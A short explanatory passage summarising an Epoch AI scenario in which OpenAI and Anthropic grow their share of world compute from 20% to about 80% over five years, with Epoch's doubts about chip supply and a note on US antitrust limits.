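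In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. Epoch doubts that they can keep up that pace, because chip production would eventually limit them. American antitrust law could block a merger or an exclusive supply contract, but owning or renting large numbers of chips is not in itself illegal.
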